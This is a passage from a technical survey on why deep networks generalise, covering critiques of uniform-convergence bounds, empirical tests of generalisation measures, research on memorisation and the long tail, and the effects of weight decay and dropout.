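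Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a more serious defect. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST digits, updating on one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number m of training examples rose, test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, but the spectral-norm bound and a related one by Neyshabur's group rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, ten times the data makes the error about 2.7 times smaller and the bounds at least 4.8 times larger. The bounds rose because the product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to m, and the distance between the starting and final weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. But an explanation of generalisation should predict that more data reduces error under ordinary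 training settings, as even crude bounds that count weights do.

### Uniform convergence over the networks that SGD finds

Even the best choice of class does not always repair these bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter considered the smallest class possible, which contains only the classifiers that training produces on typical training sets. They constructed a problem in which every classifier in this class has a tiny test error, but uniform convergence over the class still gives a nearly vacuous bound.

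Each input in the construction has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise is a random Gaussian vector with variance 32/D in each of its D dimensions, where D is very large, so its squared length is close to 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on the m training examples. Its weights on the signal become 2mu, and its weights on the noise become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

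On a new example, the signal contributes 2mu · 2yu = 4y to the score. The new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to all the old ones, so it contributes little. If D is 1,000 times m, its contribution has a standard deviation of about 1, and the classifier misclassifies fewer than one new example in 20,000. On a training example, the weights contain that example's noise vector, so the noise adds about 32y, which brings the score to about 36y and makes the training error zero.

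If we reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training set and leave the signals and labels alone, the score on each altered example is about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. But the altered set is exactly as probable as the original, since Gaussian noise is symmetric about zero. Uniform convergence lets us discard a small fraction of unlucky training sets, but we must discard the same sets for every classifier. The remaining sets must include some training set and its noise-reversed version. The classifier trained on the first has almost no test error but 100% error on the second, so a bound that covers both sets must be close to 100%.

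Nagarajan and Kolter reproduced the effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified the entire new set, even though it was also a typical sample from the source. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions barely affect accuracy on new data, but they ruin any guarantee that must hold for all typical data sets at once.

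The proof covers bounds that limit the difference between training and test error in both directions, as existing techniques do, but it would not apply to a purely one-sided bound. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open the possibility that uniform convergence could work for training with weight decay or other explicit regularisation. Above all, their examples are artificial, which is why their title includes "may be unable". Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, nevertheless moved away from uniform convergence and estimated test error from unlabelled data, without any measure of complexity.

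Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the failure and dispute the moral. They compare the trained classifier h with a surrogate Q, a related classifier that fits the training data less closely. The expected gap of h splits into three expected differences:

gap of h = [test error of h − test error of Q] + [gap of Q] + [training error of Q − training error of h]

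Uniform convergence then has to handle only the middle term, and Q may belong to a well-behaved class even if h does not.

Negrea and colleagues' example uses strings of 2d bits, with a label that depends on whether more than half of the bits are ones. The learned classifier is right everywhere except at the exact opposites of its training strings, where every bit is flipped. Its training error is zero and its test error is negligible, but it is almost always wrong on a data set made of those opposites, so uniform convergence fails as before. Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by discarding the first k bits of each training string and redrawing them at random for each prediction. The surrogate therefore no longer contains the exact locations of the strings that the original classifier gets wrong. With 50,000 strings of 100 bits, discarding 30 bits per string lowers their bound on the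 original classifier's generalisation gap from about 100% to less than 0.1%.

The 2019 construction rules out applying uniform convergence directly to the trained classifier, but not using it as one step in a longer proof. The hard part of such a proof is finding a good surrogate. Negrea's group show that careless choices make the argument circular, and they supply surrogates for the bit strings and for linear regression but not for a deep image network. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, still takes a similar position, writing that such bounds may be valid for interpolating models but numerically loose.

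### Whether any measure predicts generalisation

A measure that gives no useful guarantee could still rank networks correctly by how well they generalise. Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures for this ability. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, step size, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser), or 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repetitions and a second data set, of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000. Nearly all the networks reached the same low training loss, so a measure could not rank them correctly just by reflecting how well they fit the training data.

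Jiang's group scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation with the generalisation gap. This is the share of pairs of networks in which the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. Perfect agreement gives 1, random ordering gives 0 on average, and perfect disagreement gives −1. The score can mislead, because a measure that reflected only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would reach 0.362. Jiang's group therefore also computed the score within sets of networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results.

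| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm margin bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| For comparison: the true gap plus random noise of about two points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

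The spectral-norm bound separates true from random labels, but it ranks ordinary networks worse than chance. In about 77% of pairs, the network with the higher bound had the smaller generalisation gap. Networks with a higher VC dimension or more weights also tended to have smaller gaps, mainly because deeper networks did. The path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output, ranked networks moderately well. Sharpness, which measures how small a change to the weights is enough to damage the fit to the training data, did best. Its best version ranked about 74% of all pairs correctly. When the networks differed in only one setting, it ranked them about as well as an estimate of the true gap accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

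Averages of this kind can hide systematic failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 24 measures derived from the same list by their worst case across many environments, or sets of training conditions. Every measure had at least one environment in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some measures were fairly robust across 90% of environments on the house-number data alone, but none was robust across both data sets. If a quantity were the cause of good generalisation, its relation to test error should not reverse under a routine change of settings.

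Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no generalisation bound for overparameterised models can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true test error in all cases. Two sources of data can agree on the labels of every training image and disagree on the labels of all others. Either source can then produce the same training set and the same fitted network, but with very different test errors, so a number computed from that set and network alone must be far off for at least one source. To do better, a bound has to assume something about the source of the data or the algorithm. The result therefore doesn't rule out a measure that works well for natural photographs and fails elsewhere.

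More recent evidence makes most existing measures look worse. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) changed small details of training that barely affect test error and recorded how the measures responded (this is Shuofeng Zhang, not the Chiyuan Zhang of the random-label experiment). They trained ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. With SGD, the path norm was about 100,000 for the smallest training sets and declined as the sets grew. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size to each weight, and the same initial step size, the path norm was about 0.1 and neither rose nor fell consistently. Cutting Adam's step size to a tenth raised the path norm back above 100,000 and reversed its response to corrupted labels.

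Measures that depend on the raw size of the weights inevitably have this problem in many modern networks, because normalisation layers rescale the signals between layers, so the size of the weights does not affect the output. Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules for such a network can produce exactly the same classifier at every step, even though the weights grow far larger in one run than in the other.

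They also tested a measure from the PAC-Bayes family (bounds for randomised classifiers) that is much less sensitive to training details. It gave nearly identical values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although these differ greatly in difficulty, and measures of its type typically barely changed when labels were corrupted, so it fails the 2021 test. A different PAC-Bayes bound, based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, did better. It rose with label corruption and put the three data sets in the right order. But its value is the same for every optimiser, and its calculation leaves out how networks learn features during training. It can help to explain why one data set is harder than another for a given architecture, but not why one way of training that architecture works better than another.

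### Keeping the labels away from the large network

Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) took another approach, changing the training method so that the old kind of capacity argument applies. In the method they analyse, a deep network first learns a representation of the images by self-supervision, for example by filling in missing pixels, without seeing any labels. The network's weights then stay fixed, and a simple classifier, such as a linear one, learns the labels from the representation. However large the network is, it cannot memorise labels it never receives, so only the capacity of the simple classifier matters.

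The proof compares training on clean labels with training after a small share of the labels, say 5%, has been replaced with random ones. It uses four accuracies, all measured against the original labels: A on the training set after clean training, B on the training set after noisy training, C on just those training images that received a wrong label, and T on new images. Then

A − T = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − T)

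Bansal's group call A − B the robustness gap, B − C the memorisation gap, and C − T, counted as zero if negative, the rationality gap. A positive rationality gap would mean that a wrong label for an image is more helpful than no label, which would be odd. Since replacing a negative value with zero can only raise the sum, the sum of the three gaps is an upper limit on the generalisation gap.

Bansal and colleagues' bound on the gap between training and test accuracy is uninformative for a network that memorises every label. With ten classes, randomising 5% of the labels makes 4.5% of all labels wrong. Measured against the true labels, the network's training accuracy is 100% when it trains on clean labels and 95.5% when it trains on noisy ones, with 0% on the mislabelled images. The bound adds the 4.5-point drop caused by noise, the 95.5-point memorisation gap between accuracy on all training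 images and on the mislabelled ones, and any shortfall of test accuracy relative to accuracy on the mislabelled images, which is zero here. The total is 100 points. When a simple classifier was trained on a self-supervised representation, training and test accuracy fell together as label noise increased, and the bound was often close to the true gap. Bansal and colleagues prove that the memorisation gap is small whenever the simple classifier takes fewer bits to describe than there are training examples, however complex the representation. The bounds were non-vacuous for many models on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they required so much computation that the group calculated them for only two models.

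The guarantee is incomplete because small robustness and rationality gaps have been observed but not proved. It also limits only the gap between training and test error, not the test error itself, so it does not explain why self-supervised representations make classes easy to separate. It does not cover the networks in the 2017 experiment, which learned their representation and their labels together. Bansal's group suggest that such networks may also learn a representation implicitly, which would let a similar analysis apply, but they leave that open.

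## Memorisation: how fitting real labels differs from fitting random ones

An ordinary image network receives the labels throughout training, so it can memorise them. Whether it memorises the labels of real photographs depends partly on what "memorise" means. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Memorization in deep learning* and found that definitions were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory, and that many papers used the word as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting".

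### Three meanings of the word

In the loosest sense, a network has memorised its training set when its training error is zero. By this definition, the small Inception network memorised CIFAR-10 with both true and random labels, but a network that had learned a flawless rule for recognising each class would also count as having memorised it.

In a narrower sense, memorisation means fitting labels that follow no rule. Every network that fits random labels does this. This definition does not specify how a network fits true labels, which it may do by learning a rule or by storing examples.

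Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a definition that applies to single examples in any data set. For a training algorithm A, a training set S and an example i with image xᵢ and label yᵢ,

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i]

where h is the trained network and the probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. Feldman counts a label as memorised when this score exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.5.

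Suppose a training set contains a single photograph of a white peacock, labelled "peacock". Of 100 networks trained on the full set, 98 label it correctly. Of 100 networks trained without it, 12 do, and most of the others answer "goose". The memorisation score is the difference, 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86, so the label is memorised. For an ordinary blue peacock the two figures might be 99 and 97, a score of 0.02, because networks can learn the label from the other peacocks. A goose mislabelled "peacock" could score 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97. A high score therefore shows that an example is unusual, but not whether its label is right.

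Averaged over the training set, the first probability is the training accuracy. The second is the accuracy on an example left out of training, so its average is the test accuracy. The average score therefore equals the expected generalisation gap, which for the small Inception network is about 0.90 with random labels and 0.14 with true ones. The scores break this gap down by example, but explaining why true labels require so much less memorisation requires evidence about how training proceeds.

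### Shared patterns come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) defined memorisation as the behaviour of networks trained on noise, and asked whether networks behave the same way on real data. If a network stored every example separately, all examples should be about equally hard to fit. To test this, they trained a perceptron for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it classified many examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. When Gaussian noise replaced the images, error rates varied between examples no more than expected by chance. With real images and random labels, they varied somewhat more than chance, which suggests that the network still used some patterns in the images.

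Arpit and colleagues also corrupted between 20% and 80% of the training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, and then declined as they fitted the rest. The networks learned the pattern in the correct labels first and the wrong labels later.

The learned function also became more complicated as training progressed. Arpit's group measured complexity by the share of held-out images whose predicted label changes when their pixels are altered imperceptibly, by at most 0.3 each on a scale of 0 to 255. A high share means that many images lie close to a boundary between classes. The share rose on every data set, was higher for noise than for real data, and increased sharply when the networks moved from fitting real patterns to fitting wrong labels.

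These experiments used small networks and simple data sets. They show that networks learn real data differently from noise, but networks could still memorise a minority of real images. The experiments also show that networks learn in a particular order, but do not explain why.

### Agreement between gradients

In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski propose a mechanism based on how the gradients of individual training examples combine. Gradient descent moves the weights along the average of these gradients, so the weights change quickly in directions that many examples share. A direction that appears in the gradient of only one of m examples shrinks by a factor of m in the average. Removing one example barely affects a change that many others contribute to, so such changes should also help on new images. A change that depends on one example disappears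 if that example is removed, which is memorisation in Feldman's sense.

They illustrate this with a linear model that has six weights, all starting at zero. In the "real" data set, every example has one feature of its own and shares the sixth feature with the others:

| Example | Features | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Training 2 | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Training 3 | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1) | −1 |
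| Training 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| New | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1) | −1 |

Training on each example raises its own weight and the shared sixth weight by equal amounts. The average update is proportional to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 1), so the shared weight grows four times as fast as each of the first four. The model fits the data when each of those four weights reaches 0.2 and the shared weight reaches 0.8, because an individual weight and the shared weight must add up to 1. On the new example, the model outputs −0.8, close to the correct −1.

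In the "random" data set, the sixth feature is always zero. The first four weights then grow to 1, the model again fits all four training examples, and its output on the new example is 0. These weights, (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), would also fit the "real" data perfectly, but gradient descent reaches different weights on that data because the shared feature reduces the loss faster.

Chatterjee and Zielinski measure agreement by dividing the squared length of the average gradient by the average squared length of the individual gradients, then multiplying by m, the number of examples. The result can be read as the number of training examples that an average example helps at that step, including itself. It is 2.5 for the "real" data above and 1 for the "random" data.

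They then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet without explicit regularisation and computed the measure on 50,000 training images. The measure started near 1, rose to about 40 within the first few passes, stayed around 20 while the loss fell, and returned to about 1 at the end. When noise replaced the images, the values were much lower. This comparison supports the account, although it used random pixels rather than random labels. AlexNet is a partial exception, because the measure reached a surprisingly high peak on noise. The expected contrast appeared only when the measure was computed layer by layer. Values for noise were near 1 in the first few layers, but in the last, fully connected layers they were similar to those for real data.

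The theory also implies that discarding gradient directions that few examples support should reduce overfitting. In the toy example, replacing the average gradient with the median of each component leaves only the shared feature's component for the "real" data and a gradient of zero for the "random" data. Chatterjee and Zielinski report that similar changes greatly reduce overfitting in real networks. Their theorem uses the agreement between gradients to bound the generalisation gap, but they call the bound "extremely loose", so it supports the theory only qualitatively. The theory also does not explain why a convolutional network produces similar gradients for different photographs of horses.

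### The rank of the weight matrices

If true labels let a network rely on a few shared patterns, the trained weights might be simpler too. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, tested this by repeating the random-label experiment and examining the weight matrices of each layer. A matrix stretches its input by different factors along different perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values σ₁, …, σ_R. With each one divided by their sum, pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_R), the effective rank is

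−(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_R ln p_R)

Two equal singular values give 0.69, while values in the ratio 9 to 1 give 0.33. A low effective rank means a few directions dominate what the layer passes on. Yunis divides the result by R to make layers of different sizes comparable.

A multilayer perceptron reached zero training error with both true and random labels, but its inner layers had low effective rank with true labels and much higher rank with random ones. With true labels, the main output directions of one inner layer also matched the main input directions of the next, and this match persisted throughout training, whereas with random labels it appeared and then faded. VGG and an LSTM, a network for sequences, showed similar but weaker contrasts, though the LSTM did not fit the random labels completely.

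Effective rank therefore passes Zhang and colleagues' test for a measure of generalisation, since it differs between true and random labels. As with training time, this does not show that low rank causes networks to generalise, because it may be a consequence of learning shared patterns. The lowest possible rank is also not always best. Yunis suggests that language models may have to memorise rare words, which could make a low-rank solution impossible.

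### Why memorising can lower test error

Feldman argues that on realistic data a learner must memorise some labels to get close to the lowest achievable test error, and that it cannot avoid memorising useless ones as well. In the classical view, by contrast, memorisation is a sign of excess capacity.

A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, which differ in species, viewpoint and background. A few are common, and a long tail are rare. Feldman supposes that a learner cannot label a subpopulation reliably until it has seen a member of it. Among n training images, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If white peacocks make up about one image in n, memorising the single example lets the learner label all future white peacocks correctly, which lowers test error by roughly 1/n. If the lone image belongs to a far rarer subpopulation, memorising it barely lowers test error.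 The learner cannot tell from one example which case applies, so if it ignores lone examples, it also loses the useful ones.

Feldman turns this into a lower bound:

test error ≥ lowest possible error + τ · (expected number of lone examples left unfitted)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once. If α is a subpopulation's unknown frequency and E averages over the possible frequencies,

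τ = E[α² · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

The factor α · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the probability of seeing the subpopulation exactly once. The formula therefore gives most weight to frequencies near 1/n, and τ is negligible when no subpopulation has a frequency of that order.

Feldman considers 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the k-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, guessing would still label a tenth of these correctly. Not memorising the rest raises test error by about 0.17 · 0.9 · 0.47, or 7 percentage points, above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

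The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a mislabelled image is the only one of its kind, its label is still the best available guess, and the learner should memorise it. But if the training set contains many similar images with correct labels, memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm. Feldman argues that modern networks fit their training data almost perfectly because developers tune them on benchmarks with many rare images and few wrong labels.

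The main assumption is that subpopulations are so distinct that the rest of the data helps little with a lone example. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes later information-theoretic proofs that reach a similar conclusion, but adds that it is unclear how far their settings resemble typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of features.

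### Measuring the long tail

Computing Feldman's score directly would require training many networks without each image in turn, which for 50,000 images means millions of runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For every image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. They used the same runs to estimate the influence of each training image on each test image, which is how much training on the first changes the chance of classifying the second correctly.

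About 32% of ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by 2.6 points. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though they included outliers and wrongly labelled images. Because the network kept most of its accuracy without them, the long tail can account for the last few points of accuracy but not for most of the generalisation.

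Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image (score at least 0.25) influenced a test image of the same class by at least 0.15.

| Data set | Pairs | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Most affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts. When Feldman and Zhang removed the influential training images from CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of that loss came from the 888 affected test images, where accuracy fell from about 72% to 45%.

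Some of this benefit comes from near-duplicates shared between the training and test sets, since memorising a photograph helps with a copy of it. CIFAR-100 has many of these, and pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, however, and those pairs usually showed similar but separate scenes. Memorisation does not always help. The review *SoK* (2023) notes that networks probably memorise every example in the tail, but that some of these have no significant effect on any test example.

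Arpit and colleagues found that dropout and other regularisers could reduce the fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. On Feldman and Zhang's reading, Arpit's group concluded from this that learning does not require memorisation. Feldman and Zhang reply that the regularised networks still memorised a significant share of the random labels and fitted the true ones almost perfectly. A network can lose some of its ability to fit noise and still be able to memorise the rare images that matter for accuracy.

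Feldman and Zhang tested where in the network memorisation takes place by training ResNet-50 once on all of CIFAR-100, freezing everything except the last layer, and retraining that layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already placed the unusual images close to others of their class, so most of the memorisation had happened before the last layer.

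### Suppressing memorisation

Becker and colleagues examined the same internal features with their random-label prediction head, the extra layer that recovered about 70% of random labels from a ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet. There were 100,000 possible labels, so guessing would almost never succeed. A head attached after the first layer recovered almost no labels, and heads attached to later layers recovered far more, even though the early layers had discarded little of the image.

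The 70% figure is not the share of class labels that the network memorised in Feldman's sense, because a head can recognise an image of an ordinary blue peacock from its features even if the network would have classified that image correctly without training on it. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between an image's Feldman score and the head's accuracy on it was only 0.08. Becker's group argue that Feldman's score measures generalisation to a left-out example rather than memorisation. The score can also miss memorisation. If a network has memorised two near-identical images, both receive low scores when training on either one is enough to classify the other.

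Becker and colleagues next used the head as a regulariser. They trained it to predict the random labels, while a penalty changed the rest of the network to make those predictions less accurate. On ImageNet, this raised the vision transformer's test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5% and lowered its training accuracy. The same penalty brought no improvement when they drew new random labels on every pass, which left the head nothing to learn, so the gain was probably not a side effect of disturbing the features.

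With WideResNet-16-4 on CIFAR-100, suppressing memorisation left training accuracy unchanged but lowered test accuracy. A vision transformer on CIFAR-100 behaved the same way, which suggests that the data, not the architecture, is the cause. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and ImageNet has well over 1,000. Becker's group suggest that with enough images, suppression makes the network use features that characterise the class. With too few, the features that the training images share may be accidental, and resemblance to a single memorised image is a better guide.

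Becker's group tested this explanation in three ways. On random subsets of ImageNet, suppression improved test accuracy only when the subset was a large fraction of the whole. On a version of ImageNet with deliberately unequal class sizes, networks trained under the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. When they added wrong labels to the full data set, where memorising can only hurt, suppression helped substantially. All three results fit Feldman's theory, but near-duplicates may again be part of the explanation, because suppression did less damage on a version of CIFAR-100 with new test images in place of the duplicates.

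The penalty did not remove all memorisation from the ImageNet network. When the head was on the last of the twelve layers, random labels became easier to recover from layers 2 to 6. Penalising all twelve layers removed this effect too, but also removed the improvement in test accuracy. Some detail about individual images may therefore be useful in intermediate layers even where memorisation in the last layer is harmful.

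### Learning a rule together with its exceptions

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) describes a problem, simple enough to solve mathematically, in which a learner has to both learn a rule and memorise random labels. Each input x is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows the rule, which is the sign of w*·x for a fixed hidden vector w*. With probability ε, its label is a "fact", which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner sees n = αd examples and does not know which are facts.

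To the learner, the facts are the same as label noise that makes a fraction ε/2 of the labels wrong, but success here requires two errors to be low. Farné and colleagues measure the rule error, which is the fraction of new inputs on which the learner does not follow the rule, and the recall error, which is the fraction of training facts it gets wrong.

A linear classifier cannot achieve this once there are many examples per dimension. If it finds w* exactly, it gets half of the facts wrong, and bending it towards the facts damages the rule. Farné and colleagues therefore study kernel regression, which is equivalent to an infinitely wide two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Its output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples,

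f(x) = w₁K(ρ₁) + … + wₙK(ρₙ)

where ρᵢ is the inner product of x with training input xᵢ, divided by d, and K is a fixed function called the kernel. In high dimensions, two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so ρ is close to 0, while for an input and itself ρ is close to 1. Only two properties of the kernel then matter:

a = K′(0) and b = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The first, a, is the strength of the linear part, which learns the rule. The second, b, is extra similarity that each input has only to itself. This extra similarity lets the learner correct its answer at one training input with almost no effect elsewhere.

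With squared loss and a weight penalty of strength λ, the penalty that gives the lowest rule error is

λ = a · (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − b

or as close to zero as possible if this is negative. In the training equations, b and λ both dampen the fit of the linear part, so a larger b leaves less for the penalty to do. But only b also helps to recall facts. If b is too small, the best rule learning requires a positive penalty, and the learner forgets some facts. If b is too large, recall is perfect but the rule suffers. When b is exactly a · (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1), the penalty can go to zero, and the learner recalls every fact while learning the rule as well as any kernel in this family can.

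When 10% of the examples are facts, the ideal kernel has b = 0.94a. The kernel for ReLU units has b = 0.36a, so it learns the rule best with some penalty. At about 2.2 examples per dimension, the ideal kernel recalls every fact and has a rule error of 20.84%. The lowest rule error any method could achieve, even without recalling the facts, is 20.08%.

Memorising the facts therefore does little harm to learning the rule here, but the ideal ratio of b to a depends on the share of facts, which a learner would not normally know. With hinge loss, which penalises only answers that are wrong or too close to the boundary, no kernel achieves both perfect recall and the lowest rule error that this loss allows. For large α, the rule error of kernel regression with squared loss falls only as 1/√α, whereas the best possible error falls as 1/α, so a hundred times more data reduces them by factors of ten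 and a hundred respectively. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can reach the faster rate and still recall the facts.

They also built a version of the task from CIFAR-10, in which the rule labels cats +1 and dogs −1, and automobiles, a fifth of the training images, have random labels. Fixed kernels showed a similar trade-off between learning the rule and recalling the random labels. Deeper networks that learned their own features reduced this trade-off substantially, generalising better while still recalling the random labels. This version is easier than the mathematical model in one respect, because a network can tell automobiles from cats and dogs by appearance, whereas the model's facts and rule-following examples look alike. The theory also covers only fixed features, so it does not explain how training a deep network produces features that support both generalisation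 and recall.

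## Explicit regularisation: weight decay, dropout and what happens without them

The weight penalty in Farné and colleagues' model is a form of explicit regularisation. Zhang and colleagues tested whether explicit regularisation explains why large image networks generalise by training networks without it. Test accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points for their best network on CIFAR-10 and by 18 points on ImageNet. It stayed far above chance on both, so explicit regularisation does not seem to be the main reason these networks generalise. Later research suggests that weight decay and dropout also affect training in ways that have little to do with limiting capacity.

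### How weight decay works

Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss L:

L_λ(w) = L(w) + (λ/2) · (w₁² + w₂² + …)

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty with respect to each weight is λ times that weight, so a step of SGD on the penalised loss is

w (new) = w (old) − η · (g + λ · w (old)) = (1 − ηλ) · w (old) − η · g

where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the original loss. Each step shrinks every weight by the same small proportion and then makes the usual update. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, for example, a step removes 0.005% of each weight. A weight that had no effect on the loss would lose about 63% of its size in 20,000 steps.

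On the classical view, the penalty effectively confines the weights to a ball around zero whose radius depends on λ. A smaller ball contains fewer classifiers, so weight decay reduces capacity.

The penalty and the shrinkage are not equivalent for optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. If λw is added to the gradient, Adam rescales it too. AdamW, a common optimiser for vision transformers, rescales only the gradient of the loss and shrinks the weights directly.

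Shrinking the weights at every step does not drive them to zero, because the updates keep adding to them. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, calculates where the two effects balance. Suppose that late in training the optimiser's updates have a constant average squared length C and are independent of the current weights. The average squared length of the weights then changes according to

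‖w‖² (new) = (1 − ηλ)² · ‖w‖² (old) + η² · C

and stops changing when ‖w‖² is about ηC / (2λ). Doubling λ therefore has the same effect on the final size of the weights as halving the step size.

### How dropout works

Dropout switches off each unit with probability p at every training step. In the usual version, it also multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average signal the same. After training, all units stay on. The original aim was to stop units from depending too closely on one another. Each step trains a different sub-network, so one can also see the finished network as an implicit combination of exponentially many models, as *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) notes.

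In linear regression, we can calculate the average effect of dropout exactly. The model predicts y by the sum of wⱼxⱼ over all inputs j. Dropout multiplies each input by a random factor rⱼ, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. The mean of rⱼ is

(1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) = 1

and its variance is

(1 − p) · 1/(1 − p)² − 1² = p/(1 − p)

The factors are independent, so the variance of the prediction is the sum of wⱼ²xⱼ² · p/(1 − p) over all inputs. The average squared error equals the squared error of the average prediction plus this variance:

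average of (y − Σ wⱼrⱼxⱼ)² = (y − Σ wⱼxⱼ)² + p/(1 − p) · Σ wⱼ²xⱼ²

On average, then, dropout is ordinary least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.11 when p is 0.1.

Suppose both inputs are 1 and the target is 2. Without dropout, the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both fit perfectly. With p = 0.5, the weights (2, 0) predict either 0 or 4, so the squared error is always 4. The weights (1, 1) predict 0 a quarter of the time, 2 half of the time and 4 a quarter of the time, so the average squared error is 2. Dropout therefore favours spreading the weight over both inputs. Weight decay does too, but dropout scales the penalty on each weight by the square of its input, so a weight on an input that is nearly always zero is barely penalised.

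The formula is not exact for deep networks, because the masked signals pass through non-linear layers. In *Explicit Dropout*, Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026) derive penalties of this kind for the layers of a transformer and use them in place of random masking. The penalties matched or outperformed ordinary dropout on image, video and audio tasks. Dropout's benefit therefore does not seem to depend on randomness, although similar accuracy does not prove that the two methods produce the same network.

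Many recent image networks use a variant of dropout called stochastic depth, or drop-path. It skips whole blocks of layers at random during training, so the network's depth varies from step to step.

### The 2017 runs with and without regularisers

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tested weight decay and random cropping, a form of data augmentation, but not dropout. The table gives test accuracy after training on true labels.

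| Network | Cropping and weight decay | Cropping only | Weight decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.05% | 89.31% | 86.03% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | – | – | 83.00% | 82.00% |
| Small AlexNet | 81.22% | 79.66% | 77.36% | 76.07% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | – | – | 53.35% | 52.39% |
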